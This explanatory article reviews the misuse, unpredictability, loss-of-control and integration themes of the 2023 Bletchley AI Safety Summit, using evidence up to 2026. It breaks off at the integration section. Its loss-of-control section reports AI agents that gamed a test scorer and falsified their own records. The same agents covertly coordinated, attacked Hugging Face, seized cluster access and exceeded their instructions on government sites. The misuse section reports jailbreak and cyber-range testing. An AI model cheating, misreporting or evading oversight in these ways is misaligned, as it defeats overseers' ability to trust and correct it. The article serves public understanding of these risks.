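# The four risk themes of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control and integration into society

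## How the summit came to discuss four kinds of risk

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Second World War codebreaking site in Milton Keynes. On the first morning, the delegates split into four closed roundtables, each on one kind of risk. The first discussed misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. The second discussed unpredictable advances, meaning capabilities that developers did not foresee before they trained or released a model. The third discussed loss of control, in which people can no longer oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The fourth discussed integration into society, meaning the wide use of AI in public and economic life and its effects on elections, crime, rights and inequality. The UK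 published short notes on each discussion the same day.

About 150 people from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society organisations attended the two-day summit, according to the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which the UK government issued as host on 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, were represented, as was the European Union. Participants discussed the four kinds of risk on the first day. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had prepared the summit as one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives, described the second day to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Sunak chaired a session in which "like-minded" governments and nine AI developers agreed on safety tests before the release of new models. China did not take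 part in that session but joined a parallel meeting of ministers, which backed a scientific report on the state of AI research, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The summit focused on "frontier AI". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a public introduction to the event, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that equal or surpass "today's most advanced models". The definition sets no fixed level of ability, so the frontier moves whenever someone builds a better model. In 2023 the term mostly meant large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. The government also included narrow AI, built for one task or a few, where it could do serious harm. Clifford told MPs that the term's meaning had been contentious before the summit.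 He also explained why the summit was held that autumn. GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train, and he expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost ten to a hundred times as much.

### From two risks to four

The UK government began without a list of risks. On 4 September 2023 it announced that the summit would deal with dangers that the most powerful AI systems create or make much worse, and it gave one example, the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. It also set five objectives, the first of which was a shared understanding of the risks.

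The introduction followed on 25 September. In it, the government divided the risks for the first time, into misuse and loss of control. Misuse covered cases where new AI capabilities help a "bad actor" carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems. Loss of control covered advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". This wording only implies the danger, which is that the attempt to align them fails.

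The government also gave a paragraph to misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, mainly to say it thought existing international processes and each country's own policies were the better place for them. It cited work at the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. But Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that nine of the countries that came to Bletchley, among them China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, had no seat in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership.

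The government kept revising the introduction until 31 October. The change log on its landing page, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists a new date for an online question session, a summary of consultations and a list of attendees, but no changes to the risks. An early PDF copy, the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, describes the same two risks in almost the same words. So on the eve of the summit the introduction still focused on two risks, although the programme by then had four.

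That programme came out on 16 October, again under the title of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It is the earliest of these official papers with the four themes, each of which had a brief of a sentence or two:

1. *Risks to Global Safety from Frontier AI Misuse.* The delegates were to discuss the dangers of "recent and next generation frontier AI models", and the brief named biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples.
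2. *Risks from Unpredictable Advances in Frontier AI Capability.* The brief spoke of "unpredictable 'leaps' in frontier AI capability as models are rapidly scaled", that is, as developers train them with more computing power and data. It also took in forecasting methods and the implications for open-source AI.
3. *Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI.* Here the question was "whether and how" very advanced AI could bring about a loss of human oversight, what dangers would follow, and which "tools to monitor and prevent these scenarios" exist.
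4. *Risks from the Integration of Frontier AI into Society.* The examples were "election disruption, bias, impacts on crime and online safety, and exacerbating global inequalities", and the delegates were also to compare what countries already do about them.

The summit programme kept misuse and loss of control from the introduction. Under integration into society, it brought back some of the topics that the government had sent to other forums three weeks earlier, particularly bias, but not mass automation. The introduction had also mentioned unpredictability, but as a reason to act quickly, because the capabilities of coming models were "very difficult to predict – sometimes even to those building them". The programme listed unpredictability as a kind of risk, with its own roundtable.

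The official papers do not identify who expanded the list from two risks to four, and they give a reason for only one of the additions. In a press release of 25 October, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government said it had included integration "recognising that AI can have broader impacts on society too", though the focus remained on misuse and loss of control. After the summit, Clifford told MPs that the organisers had taken a "quite broad view" of safety, including bias, electoral interference and misinformation. He argued that AI had not created most of these harms, but that a rapid growth in capability might amplify them until they differed in kind as well as in size. This argument supports the theme on integration. The papers contain no similar argument for a separate theme on unpredictable advances, although Clifford cited unpredictability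 as a reason for holding the summit.

There is only limited evidence that the consultation the government ran beforehand led to the choice of four risks. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's summary of 24 events, reports that participants broadly accepted the summit's choice of risks but raised others, including deepfakes, lost jobs and discrimination. The introduction announced four events with official partners. Two of them, at the Alan Turing Institute and the British Academy, took place in the week before the programme came out, and the other two took place after it. The government said that the consultation had helped to "shape our ambitions" for the summit, but did not claim that it had changed the agenda.

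Nine days after the programme, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that grouped the risks in yet another way. The paper was meant to inform the delegates and did not represent government policy. It divides the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The societal harms are a degraded information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias. Misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. False information falls under misuse if it is spread deliberately and under societal harms if it is not. *Frontier AI* describes two ways of losing control, which can combine. People may hand over one important decision after another until they can hardly take them back, or AI systems may act to gain influence and reduce human control. The second route requires both a disposition to act in this way and the ability to succeed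 against countermeasures, and the government noted that experts disagree sharply about how likely it is.

Unpredictability is covered mainly in the chapter on capabilities, not under its own heading among these risks. The chapter distinguishes a model's general performance from its particular abilities. When developers train a model with more computing power and data, its error at predicting the next word falls along a regular curve, and its average score across many different tests also rises fairly regularly. But nobody can reliably predict which new abilities the larger model will have. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size, though researchers dispute how to interpret those cases.

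The consequences for safety come later in the paper, among six "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that can aggravate many separate dangers:

- Designers struggle to make a system safe in an open-ended field such as conversation, where they cannot check every use.
- Evaluators lack established methods.
- Developers and authorities may be unable to track how people use a model.
- The industry has no settled safety standards.
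- Competing companies have too little incentive to invest in safety.
- A few firms may come to dominate the market.

Surprise, on this account, makes the other risks harder to manage. It is not a fourth risk next to them.

### From a closed room to a published text

The organisers kept to the programme on the opening morning. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, the technology secretary promised delegates "four themes of risks" and demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new team for evaluating AI models. She conceded that some of the risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing".

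Helen Margetts, an Oxford political scientist who attended the first day, put the size of each roundtable at 35 delegates in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The sessions on risk ran in parallel, according to UKTN's news report *AI Safety Summit’s day one agenda revealed* (2023). The four sessions would therefore have held 140 delegates, close to the whole attendance, so a typical delegate probably heard one discussion and learned about the other three second-hand.

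Clifford told MPs that each roundtable opened with a presentation of the government's own research. One presentation, on bias and social harms, described a test in which researchers changed the cues about a user's social class. The model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed working class. Emran Mian, the senior official who gave evidence beside Clifford, said that this early work had "animated" the discussions and that much of it had not yet been peer reviewed. Any resemblance between the delegates' concerns and the government's may therefore be partly due to these briefings.

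Each of the four risk roundtables had a chair from outside the British government: François-Philippe Champagne, a Canadian minister, for misuse; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for unpredictable advances; Josephine Teo, a minister from Singapore, for loss of control; and Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute for integration into society. Four more roundtables in the afternoon covered what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The organisers kept the press out of the rooms, and the chairs reported on the discussions in a livestream at the end of the day, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*.

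The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the roundtables of 1 November, with roughly half a dozen points for each theme. The government had promised "conclusions from each session" in the programme, but it published "key discussion points, themes and emerging issues". It had "discussed" these with the chairs, which is weaker than having the chairs write or approve them, and it issued them as host of the summit, "not as a UK government policy document". The word "bias" had also disappeared from the brief for the fourth theme since October, without explanation, even though bias was the subject of a demonstration on the morning of 1 November.

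The roundtable summaries are fair evidence that a point came up and that the host, after talking to the chair, thought it worth publishing, but they are poor evidence that the participants agreed with it. No point carries a speaker's name or a count of supporters, and many begin with "we need" without making clear who "we" are. In the consultation summary, by contrast, the UK government explained that a view could be included even if only one participant expressed it, and that readers should not take it for a majority opinion. The roundtable summaries have no such rule, so a given point may reflect the view of one delegate or all 35.

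Participants' later accounts suggest a good deal of disagreement. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, told delegates that there was a "wide range of beliefs in this room" about how certain and how severe the risks were, Computer Weekly reported. Margetts found consensus that countries must cooperate, but not on who should lead; people argued for at least eight different international organisations. Clifford declined to tell MPs what individuals had said in the closed sessions, but he named three unsettled questions: whether open-source models are good or bad, whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and where countries that use AI but do not make it fit in.

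Governments negotiated the Bletchley Declaration before they arrived at the summit, and the UK published it on the morning of 1 November, so it cannot record what the roundtables concluded. All 28 countries and the European Union agreed to it, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. Companies, academics and civil society organisations were not parties to it. Clifford told MPs that it was a communiqué that gave "the sense of the countries" and created no formal obligations, and that it had to stay fairly general.

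In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries agreed that substantial risks may arise from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", with control meaning whether AI systems act as people intend. They attributed these issues partly to capabilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In an earlier paragraph, they called human rights, fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias "critically important" and welcomed the work on them in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives".

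This is very nearly the September arrangement, with two risks at the frontier, unpredictability as a partial cause of both, and societal harms mostly left to other forums. The signatories agreed to that much but did not adopt the division into four. Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, did not keep to it either. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, a government web page published after the event, he again named misuse and loss of control as the two areas of greatest potential risk.

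## What the roundtables said about misuse and unpredictable advances

### Misuse

The UK government's summary of the misuse roundtable, which François-Philippe Champagne chaired, begins by saying that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. According to the summary, the risk would grow because the models were very likely to become more capable and easier for these attackers to obtain. Companies had begun to add safeguards, but governments needed to act too, especially on testing. The remaining points are mostly appeals for urgency, on the grounds that researchers had only begun to understand how the models work.

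The first claim assumes that harmful projects often fail for lack of skill. Much of the relevant information is public, but a novice has to find it, tell good advice from bad and work out what went wrong when a step fails. A language model can do some of that in conversation. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with the model than with a search engine.

They measure uplift much as doctors test a drug, by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving both the same task and the same amount of time. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use the AI model. Judges who don't know which group produced which answer score the results, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' average scores. For safety, the task stops at a written plan or uses a harmless substitute, so the trial can only approximate a real attempt.

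CSIS noted that one such trial was under way at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when the summit met. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published it in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Small teams playing attackers had seven weeks to produce a plan, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. There was no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable judges rated their plans. OpenAI published its own trial the same month, involving 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

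These results fit "slightly easier" about as well as they fit "no easier". Each group in OpenAI's trial had only 25 people. If scores within a group typically vary by two points, the two averages would have to differ by about 1.1 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a real gain of half a point would usually go undetected. So "slightly" was a reasonable guess in November 2023, when nobody had measured the effect.

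In 2025, companies had the opposite difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of scientists chaired by Yoshua Bengio, records that several developers released models with additional safeguards that year after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This does not show that the models would have helped, but it does mean that the companies no longer treated a lack of proof as reassurance and had come to accept the roundtable's view that the risk would grow with capability.

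The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because evaluators can observe a model attacking a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the taskforce that briefed the Bletchley delegates, builds such networks and calls them cyber ranges. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a series of steps to take it over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

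The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders had planted a weak path in earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says this was to see whether a model could find a way in by itself.

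AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429 in model usage. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Constantin, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

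The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that apply in public use, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result therefore shows what these models can do when nobody tries to stop them, but it is much weaker evidence of how far an ordinary subscriber would get. It also does not strictly measure uplift, because no group of people attempted the same task without AI. But if a model can do all the technical work alone, the user's own skill matters very little to that part of an attack, and "slightly easier" is no longer a good description of the model's effect.

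Much then depends on the safeguards. OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get round their restrictions on cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and sets stricter limits for those it considers higher risk. The true figure could therefore be far lower, but it would still be unwise to rely on refusals alone.

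Government action, the summary's main request, has been uneven. Just before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as CSIS pointed out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain did take up testing. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release, and concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the model's cyber capability, according to Constantin. OpenAI still released the model, with safeguards, and the public learned of the test about two weeks later. On the day AISI published its findings, NCSC, the government's cyber agency, told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*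 (2026) that their "risk calculus" had changed.

Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still largely true on 3 November, when the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in the coming months. His reason, which Martin quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale, not that AI had created new kinds of attack.

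Three weeks later the agency did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, though not necessarily in attacks overall. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Many attackers had combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The roundtable had mentioned both the spread of fairly capable models and the abilities of the best one, and so far the spread seems to have done more damage.

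CSIS raised a different objection soon after the summit: the discussion of cybersecurity seemed to cover only non-state attackers. Officials in Washington worried at least as much about China stealing the AI companies' secrets, conducting industrial espionage and running disinformation campaigns. The hosts had gone to some trouble to invite China and had little reason to start that argument. Biological weapons were an easier subject, since every country at Bletchley except Israel belonged to the treaty that bans them. The published summary supports CSIS's objection, since it mentions "bad actors" but never governments, though the closed discussion may have gone further.

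The omission matters for assessing uplift because a state agency already employs experts, so a trial with novices reveals little about what it would gain. It might gain mostly speed and lower costs, the advantages the NCSC described. The distinction between the two kinds of attacker is also becoming less clear in practice. Martin reported an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the same AI-driven hacking software.

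### Unpredictable advances

The summary of the second roundtable, which Yi Zeng chaired, begins with the observation that AI systems could already do far more than many people had predicted a few years before. Forecasts commissioned in 2021 by the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt are good evidence of this. Professional forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and the actual score was 50% (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022).

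According to the UK government's summary, such surprises were very likely to continue as investment increased. They occur even though a model's error at predicting the next word falls along a regular curve as developers spend more on computing power. The figures in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) imply that ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%.

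But that error is an average over many kinds of text, and each particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers, affects only a tiny share of it. If a model picked up ten thousand small skills, each quite suddenly but at a different model size, the average would still fall smoothly because a few skills would be arriving at every size. Someone who knew the exact curve still couldn't use it to predict which skill would come next.

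When the delegates met, researchers disagreed about whether individual abilities really arrive suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps often came from how researchers scored the answers, because many tests give no credit for nearly right answers.

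For example, suppose that an answer is ten tokens (words or parts of words) long, that the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that only a perfect answer counts. The chance of success is then *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 0.1% |
| 0.80 | about 11% |
| 0.90 | about 35% |
| 0.95 | about 60% |

The first step in the table is the largest per-token improvement, but it raises success by only 11 percentage points. The last two steps together are half as large and add almost 50 points. The weakest model would also look entirely incapable on a 100-question test, where it would have about a 91% chance of scoring zero. Much of the suddenness disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems or used enough questions to detect very low success rates, though they did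 not argue that sudden abilities are impossible.

Their argument is persuasive about the cause of many jumps, but it offers limited reassurance about safety. A person who wants working code, or a complete break-in, has no use for partial success either. A smooth measure helps a forecaster only if somebody chose the right one beforehand and knows what level is enough for the task to succeed.

The cyber tests of 2026 fit this picture well. On The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 on average and Mythos Preview 22, according to AISI. That is a respectable advance in steps, but it raised the share of finished attacks from none to three in ten. The contrast was starker on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed completely and GPT-6 Astra succeeded completely. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports smaller gains between the same two models on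 a graded set of challenges using real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the advance looks much less sudden on Irregular's challenges.

It still surprised the testers. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that Constantin quoted. This also bears on the Zeng roundtable's last point, that sharing evaluation tools does not remove the risk. Zero Energy took five months to build, and after its first use it could no longer separate the two strongest models by success rate.

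The roundtable also argued that people connect models to other systems after release, in too many combinations to check. Given 20 tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, a user could connect more than a million different sets. If the order of use matters, a sequence of just ten actions can take about ten trillion forms. Most of these are harmless or pointless, and testers can focus on the most likely ones, but they cannot test tools that nobody has written yet. In November 2026 the NCSC described attacks that combined AI models with existing hacking software. Security professionals had created the software for authorised tests of their clients' defences, but others connected it to the models. Martin reported that the agency found nothing new in the individual tools but saw "an uplift in capability" from the combination.

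The UK government's summary also states that the properties that make AI useful in health or science make it dangerous too, and that the promised benefits did not justify rushing tests. Developers were to test new models in "secure conditions". This has proved difficult. According to Martin, four companies (OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic) had models that got into real systems while undergoing security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

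Open-weight models came up at this roundtable because their release is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, block an account, add a safeguard or shut the model down. Once it publishes the parameters, it can do none of this, and anyone can keep a copy, run it in private and retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. This matters much more because developers cannot reliably tell in advance what a model can do, and so may release a dangerous one by mistake. The summary also says that open models offer transparency and enable research, and calls for further discussion. CSIS found the delegates generally sceptical of open models, and thought they had Meta's Llama 2 almost exclusively in mind.

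The harm such a mistake might do depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In 2025 AISI estimated from internal evaluations that open models were six to ten months behind in cyber capability, and in 2026 it found that the gap had narrowed. If the 2025 figure held, an open-weight model matching the Astra models would appear some time in 2027, and no company's safeguards would restrict its users. AISI warns against such extrapolation because open models may not reproduce the most recent jumps in capability. Either way, defenders have some months to repair their systems, but judging by the NCSC's account, many organisations seem not to have taken basic security measures yet.

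The brief for this roundtable had included "emerging forecasting methods", but none of the published points deals with them. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has since kept an unusually open record of its own forecasting. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses humans by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

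Their forecasts then moved the other way. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for the "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The term means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August the group made few changes to its forecasts and felt somewhat more confident, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

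That confidence lasted less than three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November, so they concluded that the model was wrong. However, METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3, and a figure near the bottom of that range would conflict much less with the model.

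## What the roundtables said about loss of control and integration into society

### Loss of control

According to the UK government's summary of the third roundtable, which Josephine Teo chaired, the AI systems of November 2023 were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a person to prompt them, generally failed when asked to plan over time towards a goal, and could do little in the real world. These were limits on the systems' abilities rather than safeguards, so the reassurance could last only as long as the models stayed weak. The summary also says that future models were expected to improve in all three respects.

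An incident in July 2026 shows how much they have improved. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The company launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and each agent was meant to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible.

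METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. Around 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat on the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the strings. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the strings were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

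The roundtable's first reason, that AI systems need human prompting, held in July only in a narrow sense. People started every run, but agents then took many of their instructions from other agents. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose assignments traced back to it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the episode a "warning shot" and acknowledged that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

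Planning has improved even more. In 2023, the UK government noted in its discussion paper that agents often got stuck in loops or failed at a crucial step. The agents of July 2026 divided up the work, kept large projects going for days and continued what others had begun. A single agent can also work for a long time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardest simulated network. But persistent agents can still show poor judgement. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and some disrupted each other's work.

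The agents acted in the world by running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtaining a limited amount of private data and later gaining administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. All of this happened on computers, which hospitals, banks and power companies also depend on.

The July attack on Hugging Face counts as a loss of control only if the term covers systems that people can still stop. OpenAI was able to stop this one. It began shutting down the test runs after a security alert on 19 July, and it later locked away the model mainly responsible. Oversight had failed much earlier, though. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. The attack began on 11 July, eight days before the alert. Agents also tried to falsify the records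 that people would use to check on them, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This strengthens whatever the model did to succeed, including any cheating that nobody notices. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved. The discussion paper had described AI systems that act to gain influence as one route to losing control. The July agents collected passwords and access that might prove useful later, but apparently to get a better score, so a system can seek influence without valuing it for its own sake.

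METR's account is strong evidence, with some limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators wrote that they had noted every important removal. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The roundtable had warned against overreliance on AI, and this investigation of an AI incident depended on AI.

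Like the second roundtable, the third had asked for rigorous tests under secure conditions, and OpenAI's agents escaped from exactly such a test.

In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, a speech from February, Teo (2026) said that when the summits began at Bletchley, "AI agents were not a thing" and "nobody was talking about them". Few people did use agents then, but a week before the summit the UK government had explained in its discussion paper how to build one from a language model, and had named AutoGPT as the best-known example. The government also noted that many leading researchers and companies wanted to build agents with general abilities beyond those of humans. The summary of Teo's own roundtable does not use the word "agent", but it refers to planning towards a goal and acting in the world, which is what agents do. The delegates had identified the danger but probably did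 not expect it so soon.

By May 2026, Minister Josephine Teo was citing studies of agents that try to spread copies of themselves at the expense of safety. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026), she mentioned loss of control as a security concern that experts were raising, and asked researchers to make AI easier to monitor and control as well as more capable.

### Existential risk and the suggestion of a pause

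According to the UK government's summary, current models did not present an existential risk, and it was unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would "substantially evade human oversight and control". But there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models that were misaligned, misused or poorly controlled.

The last step is a weak claim, which people can accept whether they put the danger at one in a thousand or one in two. It also covers misuse, the subject of another roundtable. The events of July 2026 are mostly relevant to the second step, because agents did evade oversight for a time. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival, since people regained control once they noticed the problem.

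Because of this uncertainty, the roundtable suggested that governments might consider greater restrictions on, or "potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development", so that people could enjoy the existing benefits of AI while safety research continued. The summary adds that the value of such measures would depend on whether governments could ensure compliance and prevent "bad actors" from getting around them.

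OpenAI tried a version of this on itself in 2026. After the July incident, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August. The company used the time to isolate its research computers better and extend its monitoring. It estimated that the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

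Anthropic, its main competitor, saw no need to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities in its models, but weakened this commitment in February 2026. In August it argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing".

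The following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI then paused again on its own. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company made the decision hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI dated the pause earlier, from 20 September to 1 October, and said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

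During that second pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". When training resumed, the company barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

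These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work and start again without collapsing, which was far from obvious in 2023. They were also much smaller than the pause the roundtable had in mind. One lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, which was enough time for engineers to improve isolation and monitoring but not to work out why advanced models behave as they do. OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

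The roundtable's caveat about compliance also applies, and "bad actors" are not the only difficulty. A well-meaning competitor that trusts its own safeguards can also carry on, as Anthropic did, and the company that pauses loses ground. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers and government measures that "shift incentives". The idea had advanced little since the roundtable asked for "new incentives and levers" in 2023, and OpenAI was still promising concrete proposals.

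One candidate comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI concedes that such rigour is still an aspiration for AI. This rule would put the burden of proof on developers, although a government would still need people able to judge the documents and the power to refuse permission.

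OpenAI went further on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accepted the need for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Three years after Bletchley, developers and governments have yet to agree on where such limits should lie or who would enforce them.

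### Integration into society

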